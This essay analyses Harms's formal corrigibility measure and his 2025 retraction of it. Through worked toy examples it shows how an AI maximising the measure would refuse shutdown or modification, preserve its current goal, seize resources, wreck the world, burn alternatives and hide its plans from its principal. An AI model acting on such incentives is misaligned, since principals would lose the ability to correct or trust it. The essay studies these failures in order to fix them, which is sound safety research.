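In some notes on human values, Harms takes a less mathematical approach to how a person changes over time. He treats Max at one moment and Max at the next as separate agents who might cooperate on fair terms, so that neither today's principal nor the many later ones would simply prevail. But he says he is confused about how this would work. What somebody does now determines which of their future selves will exist, and he doubts that they owe anything to the selves who never will. He didn't offer the idea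 as a repair to the formula.

### Locking in today's principal

A reader objected that an AI which cares only about the present has a reason to preserve its current goal. On 6 November it wants to serve the principal of 6 November. It can foresee that tomorrow it will want to serve a slightly different person, so it might alter itself to keep serving today's principal forever. One early command would then be fixed permanently, as under the plain average, but the AI would have done this deliberately. The reader thought that if the AI instead cared about nothing that happens after today, it might be bad at long-range planning.

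Harms first replied using the plain-English idea of corrigibility. A corrigible agent that noticed this about itself would tell its principal that tomorrow's version might not answer to today's principal, and ask whether that should be fixed. If the principal already knew and could change the arrangement, the agent would leave it alone.

He then tried to work out what the formula implied if only today counted. Everything that happens later, including the AI's own future behaviour, would be part of the outcome that today's principal cares about. The AI would alter itself to serve today's principal above all their future selves if the principal's action showed that they wanted this, but not if it showed that they wanted the AI to keep listening to them tomorrow.

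Most orders show neither. When somebody says "make paperclips", the AI has to consider what kinds of people would say that. If nearly all of them value only paperclips, it should make the order impossible to cancel, since such people would hate for their later selves to cancel it. Harms agreed that this case would be a problem.

The choice of $Q$ makes this case more likely, because $Q$ favours simple values and wanting only paperclips is among the simplest. Suppose that $Q$ gives this obsession a probability of one in a thousand, and that anyone who has it always asks for paperclips. Everyone else has more varied values and asks for paperclips one time in ten thousand. Then about ten in every eleven people who say "make paperclips" are obsessives. So an ordinary person who asks for some paperclips gets an AI that will never let them change their mind.

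A more realistic $Q$ would make this less likely, as would a principal who explicitly said that later orders take priority. The reader accepted Harms's answer but still doubted that developers could easily train a competitive AI whose ultimate preferences were all short-term.

### A stop order in mid-task

Harms extended the formula so that a principal could order paperclips and later tell the AI to stop, but he never worked through that example with the present-weighted version. It isn't obvious that the AI would stop under that version.

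Suppose the principal orders paperclips on Monday, and the AI builds machines to make them. On Tuesday the principal tells it to stop. If the AI by then gives nearly all the weight to Tuesday's principal, it will try to obey. Whether it can stop the machines depends on how it built them, and on Monday it gave nearly all the weight to Monday's principal. It had a reason to build in a way to stop them only if the people who would give Monday's order would also want to be able to stop the work later. So the building site problem, which the one-order version seemed to solve, can return once there is a second day.

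Some weight on later rounds gives the AI a reason to install the brakes anyway. With 90 per cent of the weight on Monday and 10 per cent on the days that follow, it would give up as much as about 5.6 of Monday's 50 units of power to save 50 units on each later day. But if the later days together outweigh the present one, the AI goes back to refusing shutdown. A designer would have to keep the weight on the future large enough for the AI to preserve its off-switch and small enough for it to obey when somebody uses the switch. Harms doesn't say how to choose the weights, which depend partly on how sure the AI is about the time.

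The AI also has to decide what "stop" means when it is halfway through a job. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* describes an agent that uses common sense about how quickly its user wants it to shut down, and Cora asks whether to put the paint away first. The formula relies only on the AI's guesses about who would say "stop" and what they would want. If the word doesn't distinguish a principal who wants the machines off immediately from one who wants the furnace cooled safely, the AI will tend to follow whichever wish is more common under $Q$. A larger vocabulary would help, and the score gives the AI an incentive to provide one.

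Harms doesn't appear to have settled the matter since. His exchange about 6 November concerns an AI that alters itself, not one that someone interrupts while it is working, and the flaws he listed when he withdrew the formula in 2025 were unrelated to time.

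## How the measure rewards ruining the world

When a reader asked whether the formula could cover a principal who orders a task and then orders a stop, Harms began a reply that grew long and mathematical. While working through a toy problem at a reader's request, he found that the formula gives an AI that maximises its principal's power a reason to wreck the world. This fault is unrelated to time and affects even the version with a single order. He announced it, along with two criticisms of his plan for reaching corrigibility by gradual improvement, in a follow-up essay that *0. CAST* dates to 19 November 2025.

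### Servants who compare

In Harms's original examples, Queen Alice's servants either respond to her orders or ignore what she says and read her face. The trouble comes from servants who consider both her orders and her face and check whether they agree.

Harms makes two simplifying assumptions to show this. Each set of values leads to its own distinct order, so anyone who hears the order knows which values would normally produce it. The AI is also powerful enough to bring about any outcome it likes. Let $f(v', v)$ be the outcome the AI chooses when Alice holds the values $v'$ but gives the order of someone who holds $v$. Her power is then

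$$\text{power} = E_{v\sim Q,\; v'\sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\big]$$

The part before the minus sign is the top line of the original formula, and the part after it is the baseline. In the top line, Alice's order comes from $v$ and her values are $v'$, two independent draws that usually disagree. In the baseline, both come from $v'$, so they always agree. An AI that can see Alice's values as well as hear her order can therefore tell the two situations apart. It can raise its score by doing as she says when her order and values disagree, which raises the top line, and by ruining everything when they agree, which lowers the baseline that the formula subtracts.

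Sometimes $v$ and $v'$ are the same. The AI then ruins things in the top line too, but this doesn't lower its score, because the two parts of the formula are equal and cancel.

Harms had some doubts about the baseline in 2024, but still expected an AI that maximised this score to be obedient. He reasoned that the AI knows only $v'$ in the baseline, so it can't do much to make the outcome bad by the standards of $v$. He also thought that an AI that disobeyed in the baseline would risk disobeying in the top line. But the AI doesn't need to know $v$ if it can find an outcome that is bad by almost any values. It can also disobey in one line without disobeying in the other by comparing the order with the values.

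Harms gives no numbers, but a small kitchen shows how large the effect is. Suppose there are three equally likely Alices, who love pizza, cake and broccoli respectively. Each rates her favourite dish 1, the other two dishes 0, and a plate of rubbish −1. There are nine equally likely combinations of $v$ and $v'$. In three of them the two are the same, and the contribution is 0 however the servants behave. In the other six:

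- obedient servants contribute 1 − 0 = 1 each time, which gives a power of 6/9, or 2/3;
- servants who bring the order when it conflicts with Alice's tastes, and rubbish when it matches, contribute 1 − (−1) = 2 each time, which gives 12/9, or 4/3.

The servants who compare score twice as high as the obedient ones. The same happens with the earlier menu, where values ran from −100 to 100. If Alice never orders the wrong dish by accident, obedient servants give her a power of about 50. Adding a plate of rubbish that everybody rates −100 lets the comparing servants give her a power of about 100.

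### What the AI would do in practice

The formula rewards obedience almost entirely in situations that never happen. The real Alice usually orders what she wants, which is the baseline situation, where the AI gains by doing harm. If she orders her favourite dish 90 per cent of the time, as in Harms's example, the AI serves her rubbish at nine dinners in ten. She gets an edible dinner only when she misspeaks, and it isn't the dish she wanted.

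When Alice's order matches her values, her own opinion of the outcome cancels out of the score. The score then depends only on the opinions of the people she might have been, counted negatively. A dinner that she loves and the other two Alices rate −1 would score 4/3, the same as rubbish. So the AI has no reason to make things bad by her standards, but it gets no credit for sparing her either. If the other two would rate the rubbish even slightly lower than that dinner, the AI gives her the rubbish.

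For a powerful AI, the "other two Alices" become the whole range of values in $Q$, weighted towards simple ones. Harms says an easy way for the AI to ruin things is to alter itself so that nobody can correct it, and then turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage. It would want to do whatever a being with typical values would recoil from. He thinks this could include torturing people in particularly ugly ways and trying to do the same to aliens. He also sees his mistake as very weak evidence that a sign error could lead an AI to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

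The rest of the corrigibility score doesn't prevent this. Empowerment subtracts the power Alice would have if the AI did nothing, but that amount is the same for every AI policy. The similarity term, sim, penalises changes to her values, but in the one-order game her values are set before the AI makes its final move. If the AI leaves them alone until she speaks and then ruins the world, sim is still 1.

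The AI has to know something about Alice's values beyond what her order reveals. Her values influence the outcome directly, through the arrow from Values to the Domain, and an AI that reads her face uses that arrow. Harms's 2024 argument that the extra knowledge makes no difference therefore fails here.

The servants don't need to identify her tastes reliably. Suppose they are right with probability $r$ and otherwise pick one of the other two sets at random. Comparing then scores $4r/3$ against 2/3 for obedience, so it scores higher whenever they are right more than half the time. Guessing alone would make them right a third of the time. With a thousand equally likely sets of values, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent, only twice the rate of guessing. An AI capable enough to be worth controlling would surely know that much about the people it works for.

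### Dropping the baseline

Harms considers two repairs. The obvious one is to remove the subtraction and maximise the top line alone:

$$\text{power}' = E_{v\sim Q,\; v'\sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v',v))\,\big]$$

The other repair keeps a baseline but calculates it differently. Two more dinners help test both repairs. One is a stew that all three Alices rate 0.95. The other is a dinner with arson, in which the servants bring the dish Alice ordered and burn the kingdom's supply of the other two dishes. The smoke spoils her meal a little, so the Alice who gave the order rates this dinner 0.9. The other two Alices rate it −1.

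| What the servants do | Original formula | No baseline | Baseline with an extra draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring whatever Alice orders | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Bring rubbish if the order matches her tastes, and obey otherwise | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Bring the order 90% of the time and no dinner (worth 0) otherwise | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Always bring the stew | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Bring the order and destroy the alternatives | 1.27 | 0.90 | 1.27 |

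Without the baseline, obedience scores 1 and ruin scores 1/3. The AI also no longer benefits from destroying the alternatives, because outcomes the other Alices dislike no longer raise its score.

But without the baseline, the number no longer measures power, because a high score may mean only that the world is pleasant for most possible people. If servants can carry out orders only 90 per cent of the time, they score higher by ignoring Alice and serving stew every night. She then has no influence over her dinner, and the original formula would correctly give her zero.

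Harms worries most about unclear orders. If Alice's words don't reveal her values, the AI will serve whichever values are common under $Q$. Suppose all three Alices would say "dinner, please". A guess at the dish is worth 1/3 on average. If the servants could instead seize every farm and market in the kingdom and serve a banquet that each Alice rates 0.8, they would. The original formula gives them no such incentive, because an order that every Alice would give scores zero. Resources are useful for most goals, so Harms fears that an AI with ambiguous instructions would accumulate power until somebody clarified the instructions. The AI would at least have a reason to give its principal a way to clarify them, since a precise order is worth 1 in this example and the banquet only 0.8.

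The small kitchen example also makes this repair look more secure than it is. The score still draws $v$ and $v'$ independently, so the weight on the case where Alice means what she says falls from one third with three sets of values to one thousandth with a thousand. With a thousand sets, an AI that brings rubbish whenever she means her order scores 0.998, against 1 for full obedience. A perfect maximiser would still obey, but an AI that scores within 0.2 per cent of the maximum might ruin every sincere request.

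### One more imaginary Alice

Harms's other repair tries to stop the AI from gaining anything by looking at Alice's values. Harms explains that simply deleting the arrow that lets her values influence the outcome directly doesn't work, because the AI has to act in the real world, where her values leave traces it can observe. If a policy is selected using a model without those traces, nobody can predict what it will do when it encounters them, so the AI has to learn to ignore her values even though it can see them.

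He therefore adds another random set of values, $v^*$, to the baseline:

$$\text{power}^* = E_{v,\,v'\sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v',v))\,\big] - E_{v,\,v',\,v^*\sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v^*,v'))\,\big]$$

In the new baseline, the order comes from $v'$ while Alice holds $v^*$. The order and her values disagree as often in the baseline as in the top line, so the AI can't tell which it is in by checking whether they match. In the kitchen example, obedience scores 2/3 and ruin scores 4/9.

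Harms believes this does prevent the AI from getting anything useful out of Alice's values, and a little algebra supports him. Whatever values the AI sees, it does best to respond to an order from someone with values $u$ by choosing the outcome $d$ that maximises

$$u(d) - E_{v\sim Q}\,[v(d)]$$

This is the value of the outcome to the person who would give that order, minus its average value across everyone she might have been. The values the AI observes have dropped out. But the AI now gains from anything that other possible people hate. Bringing pizza scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Bringing pizza and destroying the alternatives scores

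$$0.9 - \frac{0.9 - 1 - 1}{3} \approx 1.27$$

So when Alice orders pizza, the servants burn the bakeries and the broccoli fields. She gets her pizza and may be fairly content, unless she wants cake tomorrow. Rewarding this is a serious failure in a measure of corrigibility, because a corrigible agent should be ready for its principal to change her mind.

Harms noticed this incentive in 2024, when he wrote that an AI could increase power, on his definition, by making a world built for one simple set of values look as bad as possible to the others. He wasn't sure how much to worry and thought the problem needed more attention. The original formula creates the same incentive and gives the arsonists the same score, because they respond only to Alice's order. The ruin he found in 2025 depends on the same subtracted term, but it is worse for the principal because the arsonists still have to serve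 Alice well, whereas the servants who compare don't.

Harms objects that this repair makes the formula even more complicated, keeps the minus sign, and doesn't cleanly capture what power means.

### How few people had checked it

Harms concluded that he should "halt, melt, and catch fire" and keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. He wrote that the most important lesson was not to trust his mathematics. He now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of any term that represents a human's values, even imaginary ones.

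When Harms published the formula on 9 June 2024, he called it "assuredly wrong", listed several defects, and said he had no faith that he could see them all. The warning was correct, but it didn't lead anyone to this fault for seventeen months. Harms says in his defence that none of the other researchers who read the work seemed to notice the fault either. But he concedes that not many people had scrutinised the mathematics, and that as far as he knows no other MIRI researcher had seriously vetted it. The reader who had accepted the one-order version seems to have accepted it less than two weeks before the retraction.

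The derivation needs only a few lines of algebra, so the flaw probably went unnoticed more from lack of attention than from difficulty. Most discussion of the sequence concerned the plain-English idea. One reviewer, commenting on *0. CAST*, admitted to not paying much attention to the formalism and thought it unclear why a formalism would matter for the way developers currently build AI. A commenter on the retraction suggested an exercise in which readers are given the idea and the formula, told that it is dangerously broken, and asked to find the flaw before they see the answer. The commenter thought that practice at attacking ambitious theoretical work is both rare and important.

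### Repairs from readers

Another reviewer under *0. CAST* suspected that the formula could be fixed so that it no longer rewards ruining the world, and wished someone would test this. The reviewer suggested two changes, each about a line long.

One proposed fix is to subtract only half of the baseline. The reviewer thought this would stop the AI from ruining the universe, though not from accumulating resources to hand to its user. In the three-dish kitchen, obedience scores 1 − 1/6 and ruin scores 1/3 + 1/2. Both equal 5/6, so the AI has no reason to prefer either. With a fourth dish and a fourth possible Alice, obedience scores 0.875 and ruin scores 1. Subtracting a smaller fraction only increases the number of possible sets of values needed for ruin to score higher. If the fraction is one per cent, ruin scores higher once there are 200 equally likely sets, and any realistic $Q$ covers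 far more than that.

The reviewer's other suggestion is to subtract the larger of what Alice would get by acting on different values and what she would get if there were no action. This puts a floor under the baseline, so the AI gains nothing by lowering the first number past that point. The reviewer doesn't specify whose inaction this means. If it is Alice's, the servants can also bring rubbish when she says nothing, which lowers the floor to −1 and restores the score of 4/3.

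If it means the AI's inaction, the AI can't control the floor. Suppose Alice then gets no dinner, which is worth 0 to her whatever her tastes. Obedience scores 2/3 and ruin 1/3, so the repair passes the test that the original formula failed. But servants who bring nothing whenever Alice's order matches her tastes also score 2/3, so the AI has no reason to do what she sincerely asks. And destroying the alternatives scores 0.9, less than before but still more than obedience.

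The same reviewer proposed redefining power so that it depends on the user's own efforts. The score would compare how well the user performs with the AI's advice against a baseline, either the user's performance without advice or that of a weak AI model given the same advice. The version that uses the user's performance without advice does well on the ruin test, because it scores what actually happens to the user and the AI can't lower the baseline. But it measures success at a task that somebody still has to choose.

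The version with the weak model again has a baseline that the AI can sabotage. Suppose plain advice lets the user succeed 90 per cent of the time and the weak model 60 per cent, a difference of 30 points. If cryptic advice lowers these rates to 80 and 10 per cent, the difference grows to 70 points. The AI would therefore give the cryptic advice, even though the user does worse with it.

A commenter on the retraction accepted dropping the baseline if "values" meant the fairly short-term goals a principal might want fulfilled. The AI would learn which of these goals people tend to have and use that distribution instead of $Q$. This would help with Harms's worry about ambiguous orders, since the AI would fall back on what people usually want rather than on what is simple to describe. It would also make the imaginary Alices more like the real one. If the learned distribution gives pizza a probability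 of 95 per cent and the other dishes 2.5 per cent each, order and values match in about 90 per cent of the draws. Bringing rubbish when they match then scores about −0.8, while obedience scores 1, so even a careless maximiser would have a strong reason not to bring rubbish.

As with $Q$, somebody would have to fix the distribution before the AI could influence it. Even then, the AI may rely on its forecast instead of her orders. Servants who always bring pizza score 0.95, while servants who carry out her orders 90 per cent of the time score 0.9, so they bring pizza even when she asks for cake.

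## Which listed behaviours the measure captures

Harms meant his formula to express the idea behind Cora's behaviour, so a fair test is how much of that behaviour it produces. He named several gaps when he published the formula, but didn't go through the listed behaviours one by one.

The results depend on what one assumes the AI will do with its knowledge. In 2024 Harms expected an AI that maximised the score to respond only to what its principal says and does, even if it knew her values from other evidence. This is the intended version, but in the written version the AI can compare her order with her values and ruin things when they match. Such an AI would be disastrous overall, but it would still have a reason for some of the listed behaviours, mostly before the principal has spoken.

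| Behaviour | Intended version | Written version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys clear orders | Captured | Opposed | Power depends on orders having their effect, but in the written version sincere orders trigger ruin |
| Shuts down when told | Captured for one order | Opposed | Over many rounds, refusing can score higher |
| Learns the principal's language, asks what she means | Captured | Partly | Clearer orders raise power, but the written version then uses them against her |
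| Doesn't force her orders | Captured | Captured | An order that doesn't depend on her values gives her no power |
| Leaves her values alone | Partly | Partly | Sim also penalises changes she would welcome |
| Keeps her alive and itself in working order | Captured | Partly | In the written version, the reason ends once she has spoken |
| Is honest and open about its thinking | Partly | Opposed | Information counts only if it improves her orders, and the written version has a plan to hide |
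| Warns her of results she didn't foresee | Partly | Partly | A warning counts only if she can still act on it |
| Limits side effects | Absent | Opposed | Fixed side effects cancel out, and ruin is a very large one |
| Prefers reversible actions | Absent | Opposed | No term compares actions by how easily she can undo them |
| Keeps tasks small, uses familiar methods | Opposed | Opposed | The AI looks for the highest-ranked outcome |
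| Stays local, doesn't enrich itself | Opposed | Opposed | With more resources it can carry out more orders |
| Tests copies of itself | Partly | Opposed | Disobedient copies reduce power, but a confident AI sees no need for tests |
| Goes dormant when she dies | Absent | Absent | Once she is dead, every policy gives her the same power |
| Takes the less drastic side when principals disagree | Absent | Absent | The formula has only one principal |

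### Orders and the principal's safety

The measure captures obedience best of the listed behaviours. A principal has power when different values would lead her to give different orders, and those orders would lead to outcomes that differ to suit her values. If the AI ignores her, her orders no longer lead to different outcomes, so she lacks this power.

Communication strengthens the first link. In the kitchen with three equally likely Alices, if Alice can only say "dinner, please", her power is zero. If she can say either "pizza" or "not pizza", and the servants bring cake for "not pizza", her power is 1/3. If she can name all three dishes, it is 2/3. So an AI that maximises her power has a reason to learn her language and to ask what a vague order means, as Cora does.

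Harms wasn't sure whether his formula would make an AI obey orders that predictably weaken the principal or reduce the AI's own corrigibility. The intended version does make the AI obey if there is only one order. After the order, only how well the outcome suits the kind of person who would give it matters, so the AI would obey Prince's order to sacrifice him for five other people. If later moments count too, such orders have the same problem as an order to shut down, and the AI obeys only if the formula gives the present enough weight.

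The AI also has a reason to keep its principal alive, because a dead person does the same thing whatever values one imagines for her. Obedient servants, for example, give Queen Alice a power of about 42.5. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she will fall to her death on the cellar stairs before she can order, her expected power drops to about 38.3, so an AI that mends the stairs gains about 4.3. The gain is the same whoever let the stairs rot. Harms also leaves open whether a corrigible agent protects its principal in general or only from the agent's own actions, and on this formula it protects her in general.

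But the formula counts only the principal's power, whereas Cora removes a rusty nail from the garage wall to protect Prince's guests as well as Prince. The formula's protection is also too broad. If Alice would be safer locked in her bedroom, with servants who carry out any dinner order she calls through the door, the AI gains the same 4.3 by locking her in. Harms treats imprisonment as an obvious case of manipulation, but the formula penalises imprisonment only for what it stops Alice from bringing about, which may be very little if an AI carries out her every order.

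In the written version, the AI needs Alice to be alive, articulate and sincere until she orders, because an order that reveals nothing about her values gives her no power. After she orders, her safety no longer affects the score.

### What the principal needs to know

The formula rewards honesty only where it makes the principal's actions more effective. For example, servants raise Alice's power by telling her things that help her stop ordering the wrong dish by accident, but not by telling her anything else about the kitchen.

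Cora's transparency goes much further. She writes down even thoughts that seem irrelevant, in case they show a flaw she hasn't noticed, and she tries to keep her thinking simple enough for Prince to follow. The better an AI becomes at carrying out orders, the less reason the formula gives it to be this transparent. If Alice can say exactly what she wants and the AI reliably provides it, she has all the power the formula can measure, even if she has no idea how the AI works.

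Some lies don't lower the measure. Suppose the servants convince Alice that the names of the dishes have been swapped. She now asks for "cake" if she loves pizza, "broccoli" if she loves cake, and "pizza" if she loves broccoli. The servants know this and bring what she wants. Her orders carry as much information as before, so her power is still 2/3, and her values haven't changed, so sim is still 1.

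Harms raised this possibility in his list of open questions, asking whether an AI may scramble the link between values and actions if the values can still be inferred from the actions, and whether it matters if the AI does this by manipulating beliefs. His formula penalizes neither. But anyone who takes Alice at her word now brings the wrong dish, and with literal-minded servants her power would be −1/3. She depends on the people who deceived her, which is a problem because she may need outside help to correct them.

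The formula penalises manipulation that forces Alice's orders or changes her values, but it penalises changing her beliefs only if this makes her orders less informative or shifts her values.

The written version also gives the AI a reason to lie about its own plans. If Alice knew the servants would punish a sincere order, she might order at random or say nothing. Her power would then be zero, so the servants score higher if she never finds out.

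### Side effects and scale

The equation multiplies empowerment by a second factor, sim, which tracks changes in the principal's values, not changes in the state of the world. The outside writer who restated Harms's sequence for a wider audience mistakenly summarised the equation as "empowerment times low impact". The mistake is understandable because Cora's stories are full of low-impact behaviour.

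The two can differ greatly. The honest talk on moral philosophy lowered the AI's score by 40 per cent. Suppose the AI instead clears every forest in the kingdom, and seeing this raises the chance that Alice cares about animals from 10 to 12 per cent. Sim is then about 0.998, so the AI's score falls by only about 0.2 per cent. Large changes to the world often change people too, so sim discourages some of them, but only indirectly.

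Empowerment doesn't measure side effects either. Suppose the servants burn a forest for firewood every night, whatever Alice orders, and her opinion of the forest is independent of her opinion of dinner. Losing the forest changes both lines of the power formula by the same amount, so the loss cancels out in the subtraction, however much she loved the forest. Side effects that depend on the order don't cancel, but in those cases the AI gains by making the outcome worse for people who would have ordered something else, as the servants did when they burned the other two dishes.

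The measure gives reversibility some accidental support. Before the principal speaks, the AI has a reason to save candle wax, because she might want to use it. Once she has given an order, though, a reversible way of carrying it out scores no higher than an irreversible one with the same result. Giving weight to later moments would favour reversibility a little, because the principal may later want to undo the work.

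The same need to prepare for any order encourages the AI to accumulate resources. Suppose it can carry out 60 per cent of the orders its principal might give, and the rest have no effect. If it acquires enough land, machinery and energy to carry out 90 per cent, the principal's power rises by half. An AI that follows the formula therefore has a strong reason to take these resources before anyone asks it to do anything, whereas Cora would give her money-making ideas to Prince and leave the decision to him.

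The formula also gives the AI no reason to keep a task small. Cora stops after a few hours of drawing cats to ask whether Prince wants more, and she rejects the idea of a factory as outside the scope of his order. An AI following the formula finds the outcome that the people who would give that order rank highest on average, so it builds the factory if they would rank its output above a few sheets of paper.

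One of Harms's readers wanted low impact as a separate safeguard for this sort of reason, and asked what would happen if killing the reader's parents somehow made the AI more corrigible. Another reader, persuaded by Harms's arguments, replied that a principal can make such safeguards standing orders, which the AI would follow unless they conflicted with corrigibility.

This would supply much of what the intended version lacks, because its main strength is obedience. But the AI starts preparing before it hears any orders, so it may already have acquired the land and machinery by the time they come. And if nearly all the weight is on the present, a standing order given on Monday counts for little on Tuesday unless the principal repeats it.

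### Errors, death and disagreement

The formula has nothing corresponding to the word "robustly" in Harms's English definition, which is why it does so badly on conservatism, local scope and straightforward methods. Harms acknowledged the omission when he published the formula, writing that nothing guarantees safe behaviour if the AI's model of the world is wrong.

However, the score relies on $P$, the best available estimate of how the world works. If this is the AI's own estimate, the AI values correction only to the extent that it already suspects a mistake. Suppose Alice could have a power of 50, but the AI thinks there's a 1 per cent chance that it completely misunderstands her orders. The AI would value a log that let her catch every misunderstanding at 0.5 at most. If it actually misunderstands her 30 per cent of the time, the log is worth about 15, but the AI still won't keep it if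 doing so would otherwise lower the score by more than 0.5. Similarly, an AI that feels sure of its work has no reason to test its copies as carefully as Cora does.

In a footnote, Harms guesses that a robust policy is one that stays stable when somebody makes the AI's beliefs less certain. He hadn't worked out the details, but a small example shows how this might help. Suppose a clever method gives Alice a power of 50 if it works and zero if it fails, while a familiar method always gives her 45. An AI that is 99 per cent sure of the clever method expects 49.5 and chooses it. If the designer lowers its confidence to 80 per cent, it expects only 40 and chooses the familiar method. Adding uncertainty could therefore recover Cora's preference for ordinary ways of doing the laundry. The designer would still have to decide how much to add, since in this example the AI switches only when its confidence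 falls below 90 per cent.

Harms also noted that the formula has no special term for warning the principal about results she didn't foresee. The formula does give the AI some reason to warn her before she gives an order, because a better-informed order may reveal more about what she wants. But many of Cora's warnings come after Prince has given an order, and they are useful only if he can then give another one.

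When Cora notices a toxic by-product building up at her factory, she expects Prince to tell her to ignore it. She reports it anyway, sets out the options and lets him choose. If Prince gave only a single order, the AI would instead guess what someone who orders a factory thinks about toxic by-products. That guess would depend on the fixed distribution $Q$, so it might be quite wrong about Prince's own opinion.

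Harms admitted that he had no account of what the AI should do when it believes its principal is dead. If Cora believed Prince was dead, or if he were missing for a long time without explanation, she would leave a note, finish any order already under way and go dormant. But the formula scores going dormant the same as acting without restraint, because a dead principal has zero power whatever the AI does.

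In practice the AI would never be completely certain that Alice is dead. Suppose it thinks there's a one-in-a-million chance that she is alive. Its actions affect the score only if she is, so it chooses them entirely for that case. It might devote everything it has to searching for her, however many people this harms. Cora, by contrast, goes dormant because she is wary of acting when Prince may be dead.

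The formula is even less useful when principals disagree, because it contains only one person's values and actions. Harms listed whether a team can be a principal as an open question. The simplest extension would add the principals' powers together. Suppose Prince and Harry must decide whether Cora should mass-produce a drug. Each is equally likely to be for or against it, and values the preferred outcome at 1 and the other at −1.

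| Cora's rule | Prince's power | Harry's power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey Prince | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obey Harry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Make the drug only if both agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Make the drug if either wants it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All four rules have the same sum. In the story, Cora refuses to make the drug because refusing is less drastic, but the sum gives her no reason to refuse. It doesn't even give her a reason to keep Harry alive, since it is still 1 if he dies and she obeys Prince. Multiplying the powers would rule out serving only Harry or only Prince, but it still wouldn't favour either of the last two rules over the other. To prefer the rule that requires agreement, Cora needs a concern for low impact, which the formula lacks.

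### Power over the world and power over the agent

Some of these failures occur because the formula doesn't match the definition it was meant to express. The English definition concerns the principal's power to correct the agent, but the formula measures the principal's power over whatever the Domain contains, even if that is only what a queen eats for dinner.

A principal can have a great deal of power over the world without having any over the agent. Suppose the Domain contains a hundred separate matters with equal stakes, and one of them is the AI's own design. An AI that obeys orders about everything else but never lets anybody modify it gets 99 per cent of the maximum score. If refusing modification lets an AI serve its principal just over 1 per cent better on the other matters, refusing gets the higher score, so it refuses. Openness to modification should be among the last things a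 corrigible agent gives up.

The day before he published the formula, Harms rejected general empowerment as a goal, giving the example of an AI that makes its principal dictator of the galaxy. With the Domain set to the whole world, the formula comes close to describing that AI. Sim gives the AI a reason to leave the principal's values alone. But the score averages over everything the principal might have wanted, so it hardly changes if he doesn't want to rule anything.

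However, his list of open questions included whether it matters if the goal is limited to the agent and the consequences of its actions, or whether general empowerment would also work. He also told a reader that he was confused about where the boundaries of power should be.

The later paper by Potham and Harms is similarly ambiguous. Its abstract limits the goal to power over the AI models themselves, but also describes the proposal as a shift from giving models fixed values to "dynamic human empowerment", which sounds much broader.

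The obvious remedy is to restrict the Domain to the agent, and the formula allows this. The AI's usefulness would then depend on what counts as part of the agent.

If the Domain contains only the agent's structure and thoughts, the AI has a reason to make itself easy to inspect, modify and switch off, but no reason to do anything else. A reader objected to the plain-English definition on the same grounds, saying that an agent concerned only with letting people fix it would be useless for curing cancer. Harms thinks an agent wouldn't be obedient or cautious enough if people could correct its structure but not its actions.

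Adding the agent's actions to the Domain restores a form of obedience. If Alice tells the AI to fetch an apple, she has power over whether it walks to the orchard and picks one. But the Domain doesn't include whether the apple arrives edible, so the AI may perform these actions and ignore the result. Harms wanted corrigibility to avoid this kind of literal obedience.

Adding the consequences of its actions makes the AI useful again but removes the restriction. Harms defines consequences as the parts of the world that would have been different, in expectation, if the agent had acted differently. A sufficiently powerful AI could have affected almost anything within its reach. Harms recognised that asking for power to correct all these consequences may in practice mean asking for power in general.

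Even a narrow Domain wouldn't make the AI's behaviour narrow. The servants who burn a forest to cook dinner already have a Domain that contains only dinner. An AI scored only on how freely its principal can redesign it might seize every data centre in the world to give her more designs to choose from. Narrowing the Domain also wouldn't remove the fault in the written version. If Alice sincerely asked for a repair, the AI would score highest by turning itself into whatever most other possible principals would hate.

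Harms's account of fixing a consequence suggests a more promising restriction. He says people fix an action's consequences by making the world resemble what it would have been if the agent had done something else, or nothing. He notes that perfect restoration is impossible, but that some effects are much easier to undo than others. One could therefore score the AI on the share of its effects that the principal can undo, which would finally reward reversibility.

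This score would be hard to combine with useful work. If Alice can undo eight of the AI's ten effects, it scores 80 per cent, but it can always score 100 per cent by doing nothing. Counting the effects she can undo would instead encourage it to make thousands of pointless reversible changes. The designer could exempt effects that Alice ordered, but then the AI must decide what her order covered. An order for a cake presumably covers using up the flour, but it may not cover cutting down a tree to heat the oven.

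## Other measures of a person's power over outcomes

Harms's formula is one of several attempts to measure how much a person can make happen. If the others share its faults, the problem probably lies in the idea of scoring an AI by how much power a person has; if they don't, it may lie in a single misplaced minus sign. For each measure, it therefore helps to check whether it subtracts anything that depends on the person's values, whether it penalises changing those values, and whether it concerns power over the AI or over the world in general.

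### Power in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that they called empowerment. Harms uses the same word for the difference an AI makes to somebody's power. In their sense, it is the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\,S'\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is the action and $S'$ is the later state. The mutual information $I$ is how much learning the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. Its unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the person could use to choose their action.

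If Queen Alice's servants always bring whichever of three dishes she orders, her empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If they bring the right dish 70 per cent of the time and otherwise bring one of the other two at random, it drops to about 0.40 bits. If they read her face and ignore her orders, it is zero. Harms's formula ranks the three cases in the same order.

The two measures can disagree because only Harms's formula takes account of what Alice wants. Suppose the servants always bring the next dish on the menu after the one she ordered. She still has 1.58 bits, because she can get any dish once she knows the pattern. Harms's formula assumes that she asks for the dish she wants, so it gives her −1/3. She would also have 1.58 bits if the kitchen offered her three inedible dishes. Letting her choose among eight ways of folding the napkin would add 3 bits, more than twenty extra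 dishes would.

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Neither term depends on anybody's values, so an AI neither gains nor loses by making the outcome worse. If Alice loves pizza, and the servants bring rubbish when she orders it but obey her other two orders, her three orders still have three different results, so she keeps all 1.58 bits. Harms's formula, by contrast, rewards this behaviour.

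Brainwashing also doesn't change a person's empowerment. If somebody hypnotises Alice so that she always orders pizza, the maximum still includes orders she could have given but never would.

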